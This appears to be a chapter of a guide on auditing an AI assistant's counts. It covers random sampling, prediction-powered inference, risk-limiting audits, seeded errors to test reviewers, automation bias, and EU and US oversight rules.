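Counting all 1,000 photographs blind would take a reviewer about 88 hours, but counting 100 of them would take about nine. That is enough to estimate how often the assistant is wrong and to correct its total for the whole batch, as long as the 100 photographs are chosen at random. A reviewer who picks them by eye may favour clear photographs, which the assistant counts most accurately.

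### The chance of meeting an error

If a share *p* of the assistant's figures is wrong, a single random check lands on a correct figure with probability 1 − *p*. In a large batch, *n* checks all do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

chance of meeting at least one wrong figure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong figure, the reviewer needs to check a random sample of 59 figures if 5% are wrong, or 299 if 1% are wrong. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives the approximate sample size.

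If the reviewer checks 59 items and finds nothing wrong, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A batch of 1,000 could still contain dozens of errors. If one of the 59 is wrong, the upper limit rises to just under 8%.

These numbers assume that the reviewer counts correctly and catches every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, *p* × *d* replaces *p* in the formula. At the 80% detection rate used in earlier examples, the reviewer needs 74 items instead of 59. At the 31% rate for broken definitions in the emissions experiment, the reviewer needs 192 items, and checking 59 would give only a 60% chance of catching at least one error.

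### Why the number checked matters more than the percentage

The formula doesn't include batch size. Batch size matters only when the sample is a large part of the batch, because each correct item the reviewer sets aside makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be wrong. The table assumes 5% of slides in each batch have a wrong figure.

| Slides in the batch | Slides needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Share of the batch | Chance if the reviewer checks 5% of the batch |
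|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 59 | 0.06% | almost 100% |

Laboratories often review a fixed share of their slides. Tanabe and colleagues recommend that an expert review a percentage of the slides that software has processed. They give no set figure, but point out that reviewing 20% is easy with 100 slides, while even 5% would be onerous with 100,000. They are right about the workload, but a percentage is a poor guide to how much a review can reveal. If 5% of the slides are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 of 100 will miss all five wrong ones about a third of the time. At the same error rate, a 5% review of 100,000 slides covers 5,000, when about 59 would give a 95% chance of finding an error.

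A larger batch can still justify a larger sample because it often covers more varied conditions. If a laboratory stained its slides in 20 groups and wants the same assurance about each group, it needs about 59 slides from each, or 1,180 in all. The sample size should depend on how many separate questions the laboratory wants to answer, not on how many slides it has.

### Correcting the total

Finding errors is only one use of a sample. The true total for a batch equals the assistant's total plus all of the differences between the true counts and the assistant's counts. Nobody knows all of those differences, but a random sample of careful human counts gives an estimate of their average. For a batch of *N* items:

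corrected total = assistant's total + *N* × average of (human count − assistant's count) in the sample

Suppose the assistant's counts for the 1,000 photographs add up to 412,000 birds. The reviewer counts 100 randomly chosen photographs blind and finds an average of 18 more birds than the assistant in each. The corrected total is:

412,000 + 1,000 × 18 = 430,000

A different random sample would have given a slightly different correction. If the differences have a standard deviation *s* of 40 birds, the standard error of the corrected total is:

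standard error = *N* × (*s* / √*n*) × √(1 − *n*/*N*) = 1,000 × (40 / √100) × √0.9 ≈ 3,800

The last factor, the *finite-population correction*, reduces the standard error because the reviewer has already counted a tenth of the batch, so only the other 900 photographs are uncertain. A 95% range for the total is about 422,600 to 437,400 birds.

The reviewer could also ignore the assistant's counts and multiply the average of the 100 human counts by 1,000. If the number of birds varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 150, this estimate has a standard error of about 14,200. The reviewer would have to count about 610 photographs to match the precision of the corrected total. Correcting the assistant's total takes fewer human counts because the assistant's counts already reflect most of the difference between crowded and sparse photographs, so the reviewer only needs the sample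 to estimate the assistant's errors.

The human counts have to be blind, meaning that the reviewer doesn't see the assistant's counts. Suppose the reviewer does see them and corrects each one only halfway to what a blind count would have given. The average difference then shrinks from 18 to 9, and its standard deviation from 40 to 20. The corrected total becomes 421,000, with a 95% range from about 417,300 to 424,700. That range is half as wide as the one from blind counts, but it doesn't contain 430,000.

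A team can also work out in advance how many photographs to count. If it wants the total to within a margin *M* at 95% confidence:

*n*₀ = (1.96 × *N* × *s* / *M*)²

photographs needed = *n*₀ / (1 + *n*₀/*N*)

If the standard deviation *s* is 40 birds, the team needs 58 photographs for a margin of 10,000 and 198 for a margin of 5,000. The team can first estimate *s* from a small pilot sample.

The standard error can be misleading if a few very large errors account for most of the shortfall. Suppose the 18,000 missing birds are all in ten photographs, with 1,800 missed in each. A random sample of 100 photographs would include none of these ten about 35% of the time. The team would then find no average difference, leave the total uncorrected and report it as precise.

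### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long known this correction as the *difference estimator*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to AI predictions and to quantities other than totals and averages, such as medians and the strength of a relationship between two variables. The method uses the AI's figures for every item, measures the resulting error on a smaller set of items with known true values, and removes it. It makes no assumption about how accurate the AI is. A poor AI makes the range wider but doesn't bias the result.

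They tested the method on data whose true values they already had. The table shows how many true values they needed to establish a finding, such as that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

| Subject | True values needed with AI predictions | True values needed without them |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 |
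| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Income and health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Age and income | 177 | 282 |

The saving varies from 15% for gene expression to 60% for protein structure. When the researchers treated the AI's figures as correct, the resulting range did not include the true value in any application.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also estimated how many plankton an underwater camera had photographed in 2014, using human labels from 2013. The plain correction doesn't work here because plankton made up a different share of the images in each year. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of plankton and mistakes 5% of other particles for plankton. If half of the images show plankton, it reports 47.5%, which is too low. If a tenth of them do, it reports 13.5%, which is too high. A team that added the first year's missing 2.5 points to the second year's figure would make it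 worse. But if the two error rates stay the same, the team can work backwards from them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for the basic method. The items with human figures must come from the same population as the rest, which a random draw ensures. If people leave out photographs that are hard to count, the correction may be wrong, and so may an estimate from the human counts alone. A team also must not train the AI on the items it uses to measure the AI's errors. If it retrains a detector on the 100 recounted photographs, the detector will probably do unusually well on those photographs, and the correction will be too small.

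Even when these conditions hold, the correction can do harm if the AI is bad enough. Suppose the assistant's counts vary as much as the true ones but have nothing to do with them. The differences then have a standard deviation of 212 birds instead of 40, and the corrected total has a standard error of about 20,100, which is worse than the 14,200 from human counts alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, *λ*, on the assistant's figures:

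corrected total = *λ* × assistant's total + *N* × average of (human count − *λ* × assistant's count)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human counts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI is biased, so a team can choose the weight that gives the smallest standard error.

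Choosing the weight from the data adds some error, which matters in small samples. Song and colleagues cite a result for bell-shaped data that the weighted method beats human counts alone only if the correlation between the AI's figures and the true ones exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human counts. That threshold is about 0.10 with 100 human counts and about 0.35 with ten. An AI that counts birds reasonably well should exceed both.

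### Choosing photographs by their predicted count

An error of 5% is one bird in a photograph of 20 and 50 birds in a photograph of 1,000. A team that wants an accurate total therefore has reason to check crowded photographs more often. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, choose each image with a probability proportional to the detector's count for it. A person then counts the chosen images, and the estimate is:

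estimated total = detector's total × average of (human count / detector's count)

Suppose there are only two photographs. The detector counts 100 birds in the first and 300 in the second, while the true counts are 120 and 300. The method draws the first photograph a quarter of the time, giving a ratio of 1.2 and an estimate of 480. It draws the second three-quarters of the time, giving a ratio of 1 and an estimate of 400. The average over many draws is 0.25 × 480 + 0.75 × 400 = 420, which is the true total. Checking the crowded photograph more often doesn't bias the result, because dividing by the detector's count cancels the extra chance of selection.

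Perez and colleagues tested the method with weak detectors on two tasks, using American weather radar to estimate how many birds left their roosts and satellite images to count buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. Without human checks, the detectors' totals were wrong by about 149% for the birds and 136% for the buildings. To reduce the error to 20%, the method needed about a third as many human-checked samples as ordinary random sampling without the detector.

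The paper's headline claim is a larger saving, a 9- to 12-fold reduction in labour. Most of the extra saving comes from assuming that people verify the detector's boxes, at 9 seconds each, instead of drawing and verifying their own, at 34.5 seconds. This is dependent verification, so a team that counts its sample blind, without seeing the detector's boxes, should expect a saving closer to threefold. The radar test can't show how much accuracy the quicker check loses, because its reference counts were also detector outputs that people had screened and corrected.

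If the detector reports zero birds in a photograph, that photograph can't be selected, so the method would never find any birds in it. Perez and colleagues add a small amount to every count to prevent this. But if a photograph with an adjusted count of 0.1 turns out to hold 50 birds, its ratio is 500, and that one photograph can dominate the estimate. Such large ratios may explain why the method's 95% ranges were too narrow in the bird test, where even the best version's ranges contained the true count only about 80% of the time.

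### Choosing photographs by the assistant's confidence

Many organisations have people check only the items on which the AI reports low confidence. In the earlier example of a calibrated assistant, the assistant reported 60% confidence on 100 of the 1,000 photographs, and those 100 contained 40 of the 50 serious errors. A reviewer who checks them can find up to 40 errors, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. Checking the low-confidence items is therefore a better use of the reviewer's time when the aim is to correct individual figures.

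But the reviewer wouldn't see the ten errors among the 900 confident figures. They also couldn't tell if the assistant was overconfident, because the results from the other 100 photographs would look the same if 90 of the confident figures were wrong instead of ten.

The reviewer can guard against this by also checking a random 60 of the 900 photographs the assistant was confident about. If the assistant got 90 of the 900 wrong, the sample will include about six of those errors on average and almost certainly at least one. If it got only ten wrong, there is about an even chance that the sample will include none of them, so this check is better at exposing a badly overconfident assistant than at finding rare errors.

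The team can still correct the total when some photographs have a higher chance of selection than others, provided that it knows each chance and none of them is zero:

corrected total = assistant's total + sum of (human count − assistant's count) / chance of selection

In the sample of 100 from 1,000, every photograph had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so each difference counts ten times. In the mixed check, a difference counts once if it is in a low-confidence photograph and 15 times if it is in a high-confidence one. If the reviewer finds 100 missing birds in one of the 60 high-confidence photographs, the team adds 1,500 birds to the total.

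Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this formula and give items a gradually higher chance of selection as the AI's uncertainty about them rises. They report that the method can save over 80% of the human labels a study would need without AI. Some of that saving comes from using the AI's predictions at all, and a plain random sample with a correction uses them too.

The method depends on how well the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy. If a photograph has a 1% chance of selection and its count is 100 birds too low, selecting it adds 10,000 birds to the total. The estimate is still right on average, but most samples would miss that photograph and leave the total too low, while a few would include it and make the total far too high.

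Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrated the problem with American survey data. They estimated support for a presidential candidate with a model whose confidence was unreliable, because they had trained it on little data. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them at random. A mixture of the two did better than either:

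chance of selection = (1 − *ρ*) × chance based on uncertainty + *ρ* × equal chance for everyone

With *ρ* at 0.5 and enough time to check a tenth of the batch, the photograph's chance of being checked rises from 1% to 5.5%. An error of 100 birds in it then adds about 1,800 birds to the total instead of 10,000.

The right amount of random selection depends on the data. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tested mixtures of random and guided selection in a simulation. When the guided part was based on uncertainty, the best weight for the random part had a median of 0.75. The paper's own selection rule needed less random selection, so this figure isn't a general recommendation. But a team that has never tested its assistant's confidence has good reason to choose most of its sample at random.

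### Audits that limit the chance of confirming a wrong outcome

Election officials have a similar problem when machines count paper ballots. They want to check whether the reported winner really won, ideally without counting every ballot by hand. A *risk-limiting audit* does this with a stated limit on the chance of confirming the wrong winner.

The officials first choose a *risk limit*, such as 5%, which *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) defines as the largest chance that the audit accepts the reported outcome when it is wrong. They then draw ballots at random, read them by hand and calculate how strongly the sample supports the reported outcome. If the evidence is strong enough, they confirm the outcome and stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots and, if necessary, count every ballot by hand, and the full count replaces the machine's result. *SOBA* (2011) says the audit can't turn a correct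 outcome into a wrong one, because the only alternative to confirming it is a full hand count.

In a two-candidate race, auditors can keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported winner got 60% of the votes in the machine count. The auditors multiply the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each sampled ballot for the reported winner, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for the loser. They return each ballot before drawing the next, and they confirm the outcome if the score reaches 20. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however many ballots the auditors draw.

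If the 60% figure is right, this test needs about 150 ballots on average. If the machines had reported 52%, each ballot would multiply the score by only 1.04 or 0.96, and the auditors would need about 3,800 ballots on average to confirm a correct report. These numbers are the same for a city and a large state, so here too the size of the batch matters much less than the closeness of the result.

A 5% risk limit means that an audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming the result if the machines named the wrong winner, not that 5% of confirmed outcomes are wrong. If the machines name the wrong winner in 100 of 10,000 contests, the audits would on average confirm at most five of those 100.

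A similar procedure could work for a bird survey used to make a decision. Suppose an agency will protect a site if it holds more than 400,000 birds. The corrected total of 430,000 is almost eight standard errors above that threshold, so 100 photographs are more than enough. If the threshold were 425,000, the total would be only 1.3 standard errors above it, and the reviewer should count more photographs.

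The team shouldn't calculate an ordinary 95% range after every 20 photographs and stop as soon as the range clears the threshold, because each extra look is another chance for an unrepresentative sample to support the wrong decision. A risk-limiting audit avoids this because its risk limit applies to the whole procedure, however often the auditors look.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that these audits check who won, not whether the exact tally is right. In *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), a reported outcome is wrong if it disagrees with a full hand count of the paper records. If some ballots are missing, the audit can therefore confirm an outcome that doesn't match how people voted. Similarly, a recount of the photographs can't reveal a part of the colony that the aircraft never flew over.

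### Errors that remain after the correction

Correcting the total hardly improves the individual counts. If the assistant's counts are 18 birds too low on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 40, the typical error is √(18² + 40²) ≈ 44 birds. Adding 18 to every count reduces it only to 40. If 50 of the 1,000 counts are seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 will include about five of them, and about 45 will stay uncorrected. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the total, but a hospital needs each patient's measurements to be right. When each figure affects a separate decision, the sample can only help the hospital decide whether to check every figure.

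The correction is also less precise for part of the batch. Suppose one island accounts for 50 of the photographs, and five of them are in the sample. With the same spread of differences, the standard error is about 4% of the island's total, compared with 0.9% for the whole batch. If the team instead applies the batch's average correction of 18 birds to the island, the result will be wrong if the assistant's average error there differs from its average for the batch, which is likely if, for example, the island has more bushes.

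Any errors in the human counts also carry over into the corrected total. If the reviewer misses 5% of the birds in every photograph, the true total in the example is about 452,600, not 430,000. This shortfall of 22,600 birds is six times the standard error, and counting more photographs in the same way won't reduce the shortfall. It is therefore worth spending more time on each sampled photograph.

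A check can have several people count the same item. *CountVideoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models count objects in short videos, had 20 people count the objects in 104 of its videos, using ten still frames from each. On average, people gave exactly the right number 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models. The most common human answer was right for all 104 videos, so using that answer for each video removed the individual mistakes.

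Twenty counts of every photograph would be far too many for a survey. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of whether image generators draw the number of objects requested, paid workers clicked on each object in a picture. If two counts agreed, the researchers used that number, and otherwise they took the median of three. This works well for pictures with few objects, but for a large colony the team needs to accept counts that differ slightly or compare the marks.

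Repeated counts don't correct for birds that everyone misses, such as those in deep shade. To measure that error, the team needs to check some of the sampled sites another way, such as by visiting them on foot the same day.

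## How to tell whether reviewers still check, and what regulators require

An organisation can easily measure how often its reviewers accept the assistant's figures, but that rate doesn't show whether they looked at the evidence. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from Spain, where police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust the tool or may have stopped judging cases for themselves.

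### Two readings of a high agreement rate

The agreement rate depends on how good the assistant is as well as on the reviewer's undercorrection and overcorrection:

agreement rate = share of right figures × (1 − overcorrection) + share of wrong figures × undercorrection

The table applies this to the batch of 1,000 photographs, in which 50 of the assistant's figures are seriously wrong.

| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Serious errors accepted |
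|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and rejects nothing else | 95% | 0 |
| Rejects 50 figures at random without looking | 95% | 47 or 48 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 50 |

The first two reviewers have the same agreement rate, although one is perfect and the other does nothing useful. The rate would also be 95% if a worse assistant got 300 of the figures wrong and the reviewer rejected only 50 of those, leaving 250 errors in the batch.

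Even attentive reviewers may agree because they aren't free to disagree. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had too many cases, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, many employees processed the notices without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy.

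### Records of each review

An organisation can learn much more if it keeps five records of each review.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, saved before the assistant's figure appears | What the reviewer can find alone | A careless guess looks like a poor count |
| Assistant's figure and marks | Which errors there were to catch | A later version of the software may overwrite them |
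| Final figure, with reasons for any change | Whether the reviewer changed anything | An approval looks the same with or without a check |
| Time spent | Approvals too fast for a real check | An open screen doesn't prove attention |
| Evidence opened | Whether the reviewer displayed the photograph or source page | Opening a page doesn't prove that anyone read it |

If a reviewer approves all 430 of the assistant's marks after six seconds, they can't have checked every one. Even at ten times the usual marking speed of 72 birds a minute, looking at them all would take 36 seconds. A longer review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer checked well, as the emissions experiment showed.

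The first reading can also show that a reviewer later discarded correct findings. In the photograph of 470 birds, the reviewer's own count of 380 includes 30 birds that the assistant missed. If the final figure is exactly 430, the reviewer has dropped those 30 birds. A colleague can confirm this by checking the 30 marks, without recounting the photograph.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias influenced the result. Suppose an attentive reviewer accepts 20% of wrong figures and an inattentive one accepts 80%. The inattentive reviewer is only four times as likely to accept one wrong figure, but 64 times as likely to accept three out of three. To find accepted errors, the organisation has to know which figures were wrong. It can recount a random sample or plant some errors itself.

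### How to plant errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that the organisation places among the reviewer's items. The team should start from photographs that people have already recounted carefully, so that it can be sure the seed is the only error. It then alters the assistant's output to imitate a mistake the assistant really makes. For example, it might delete the marks on 40 birds in the shade and lower the total by 40, or replace this year's figure with last year's.

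The choice of errors largely determines the result. Suppose altered digits make up 20% of an assistant's real errors, values from the wrong cell 30% and values that break the rules 50%. If reviewers catch each type as often as the emissions workers did, the overall catch rate will be:

0.2 × 82% + 0.3 × 77% + 0.5 × 31% ≈ 55%

Typing errors are the easiest to make up and to catch, so a team that planted only altered digits would report that reviewers caught 82% of the errors.

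The team also has to decide how many errors to plant. Making 20 of the correct figures wrong in the batch of 1,000 raises the share of wrong figures from 5% to 7%, which a reviewer would hardly notice. Planting 200 errors would give a more precise result but raise the share to 25%, and people are better at finding errors when there are more of them. Planting a few errors in each batch and combining the results over several months is better.

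Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors but not where they are. A photograph with a planted error needs the same kind of file name, date and image quality as the others, and the reviewer should not have seen it before. Its marks must add up to its total unless a mismatch is the error under test. Someone who doesn't review the batch should choose these photographs and keep the list.

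Before anyone uses the results, the team has to remove every seed, including those that the reviewer caught but "corrected" to a wrong number. The safest way is to put seeds only in the reviewer's copy, never in the master file. The software then discards the reviewer's answers for those items, and a second person checks the release against the list of seeds. If 20 seeds that each left out 100 birds stayed in the batch, the total would be 2,000 birds too low. In a hospital, no seeded figure should reach a patient's record.

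### Calculating the catch rate

If the reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeds, the catch rate is 80%. With so few seeds, chance has a large effect, and the *Wilson interval* is a standard way to show how large. For a catch rate *p* from *n* seeds, the 95% interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 58% to 92%. With 160 of 200, it would run from 74% to 85%. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 one month and 12 of 20 the next hasn't necessarily become less careful, because the interval for 12 of 20 is 39% to 78%, which overlaps with much of the interval for 16 of 20.

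The team can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewer found 40 real errors in the batch and catches 80% of seeds, the estimated number of real errors is:

40 / 0.8 = 50

That leaves ten real errors in the batch. At the two ends of the interval, about four or about 29 would remain, and that range doesn't yet allow for chance variation in the 40 errors found. The estimate assumes that seeds are as hard to find as real errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of the seeds but only 55% of the real errors, the batch started with about 73 real errors and 33 remain.

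A reviewer who rejects every figure will catch every seeded error, so the team also needs to record how often the reviewer rejects figures that the team knows are right.

### Planted threats and planted cancers

Airport security tests screeners with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a fake weapon or bomb to an X-ray image at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the method as a way to keep reviewers alert, but gives no catch rates to support it.

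In a 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 125 newly trained American airport screeners searched for threats in simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. After a period in which threats were common and they received feedback, they also did better on rare threats than they had before. Planting errors and giving reviewers feedback may therefore improve checking as well as measure it, though the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

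Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 known cancers to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, spread thinly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a test where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Reviewers may likewise do much better on a special test day than in their normal work, so an organisation that wants to measure their normal performance should plant errors in that work.

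Seeded images also test only one part of the process. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back, a failure that projected images could not have revealed. In a bird survey, planted wrong counts can show whether a reviewer notices errors, but not whether the corrections reach the final report.

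A low catch rate isn't necessarily the reviewer's fault. The EDPS warns against using human overseers as scapegoats and recommends looking at workload, procedures and screen design. Telling reviewers to concentrate won't help much if they have ten seconds for each crowded photograph.

### When overlap rises and adjustment time falls

Some warning signs don't require planted errors. Radiologists often let an AI system outline a tumour or an organ and then adjust the outline, from which software calculates the volume. Chupetlovska, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. They advise hospitals to track how long the adjustments take and how well the outlines overlap. A common measure of overlap is the *Dice coefficient*:

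Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of first outline + volume of second outline)

If the AI outlines 90 cubic centimetres and the radiologist extends the outline to 110, the coefficient is 2 × 90 / (90 + 110) = 0.9. If the radiologist accepts the outline unchanged, it is 1.

Suppose the average coefficient rises from 0.90 to 0.98 over six months, while the average time spent on adjustments falls from six minutes to two. Chupetlovska and colleagues say that automation bias could be the cause if the AI model has not changed. They present no data on how reliable this sign is, but the reasoning is sound when the coefficient compares the AI's outline with the radiologist's adjusted version, because a radiologist who changes less will push the coefficient towards 1 whether or not the AI was right.

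A better AI would produce the same pattern because reviewers would have less to correct, so the sign applies only if the model hasn't changed. Chupetlovska and colleagues also describe how hospitals can use corrected outlines to improve a model, so a hospital has to know when its model changed. Even with the same model, easier scans could raise the overlap and save time.

To find the cause, the hospital can ask radiologists to outline a few new scans and a fixed set of old ones without seeing the AI's version. It should also run the current model on both sets.

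| Cause | AI's overlap with blind outlines of new scans | AI's overlap with blind outlines of old scans | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists check less | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer |
| The model has improved | Higher | Higher | Unchanged |
| The new scans are easier | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged or more |

Two causes can also occur together, for example if the model improves and radiologists cut their checking by more than the improvement justifies.

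### Loss of skill

A reviewer who misses planted errors may be inattentive, or may no longer be able to do the task. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people keep the skills needed for oversight by practising the work that AI now does for them. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any, and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The argument is plausible, but the article cites no study that measured such a loss of skill.

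The most direct evidence in medicine is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors found fewer adenomas unaided after they had begun using AI. It compared 795 patients before the change with 648 afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of it. The doctors still examined every patient themselves. Someone who only approves an AI's findings gets less practice and might lose more skill, but the study didn't test that.

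Aviation research suggests which skills fade when people rely on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising when an instrument had failed and keeping track of their position without a map display. Recognising a failed instrument is close to what a reviewer of AI output has to do.

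The World Economic Forum article and pilots' training both point to regular practice without the system as the remedy. A team that already counts a random sample of photographs blind gets this practice without extra work, if the reviewers take turns. The blind counts also show why a reviewer is missing seeded errors. A reviewer who still finds 81% of the birds alone but misses most of the seeded errors probably isn't looking carefully at the assistant's work. One who finds only 60% alone needs training.

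### Second-person checks in drug factories

Long before they used AI, American drug manufacturers had to have a second person check certain work. At the end of each phase of production, they compare the amount they made with the amount the ingredients should have produced. If a batch should yield 100,000 tablets but yields 97,000, the result is 97%. An unexpected percentage can reveal a mistake or a mix-up.

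Section 211.103 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a second person to independently verify this yield when one person calculates it. When automated equipment calculates it, the result must "be independently verified by one person", so the equipment can replace the person who calculates the yield but not the person who checks it. Section 211.68 allows the same arrangement for several other operations, such as weighing ingredients, if one person checks that the equipment worked properly.

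Section 211.68 also requires manufacturers to check their equipment routinely under a written programme, keep records, and verify the data that goes into and comes out of their computers. So the rules require evidence that the machine works and require a person to verify its result, but they don't require evidence that this person catches errors. They also don't specify that "independently" means without seeing the machine's answer.

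That may be enough for a percentage, which anyone can recalculate in a minute, but it is less helpful if an AI camera has counted the tablets. If the camera counts 97,000 tablets when there are 95,000, a person who repeats the division will get 97% again and confirm a wrong yield.

In July 2025, the European Commission published draft rules specifically for AI in medicine manufacturing, called Annex 22, and took comments until October. The draft isn't binding, and the final wording may differ. It would keep generative AI, including language models, out of uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Where a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, the draft calls for monitoring that person's training and performance, as for any other manual task. This comes closer than the American rules to requiring proof that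 the check works.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers many uses in areas such as medicine, hiring and policing. A program that counts seabirds would not normally qualify. Under Article 14, the *provider*, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the law calls automation bias. Among other things, they must also be able to override the system's output and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*).

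Article 26 separately requires the *deployer*, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires a test with planted errors.

Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the law, this requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas could do a lot of harm.

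Two people who start from the same match on the screen may make the same mistakes. If each accepts 20% of false matches, both will accept 4% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 12% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The law requires the two confirmations but doesn't require anyone to measure how many false matches both people accept.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them.

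| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. But the new dates are fixed, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. It also explains that a system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Many hospitals could therefore keep using older systems to which Article 14 doesn't apply.

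The same regulation weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The specific competence and training requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

### Awareness without proof

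Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 for naming only providers in its duty about automation bias. They argue that deployers should share the duty for whatever they control. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but deployers decide how many cases each reviewer gets, how much time reviewers have and what training they receive. All of these can affect automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the awareness requirement just by giving notice. An on-screen warning that people tend to trust AI too much might seem to be enough, even if it doesn't change how anyone checks. They reject that reading of Article 14 because it requires effective oversight, and an organisation that never tests its warnings can't know whether they are effective. Warnings could also make reviewers reject too many sound figures, which would harm deployers and the people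 the decisions affect.

Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single decision is little evidence of it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Many decisions also have no agreed right answer. If an AI system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, reviewers may disagree about whether the selection was fair. Measurements are easier to judge because a team can, for example, recount the birds in a photograph.

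Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find this too costly to require for every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to the latest research or include a checklist that psychologists have verified. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. Testing may cost less for routine measurement than for most high-risk uses, because a team that already recounts a sample has the correct answers it needs to plant errors.

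### What data protection regulators expect

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A nominal human check doesn't necessarily satisfy Article 22. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person at the lender had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR.

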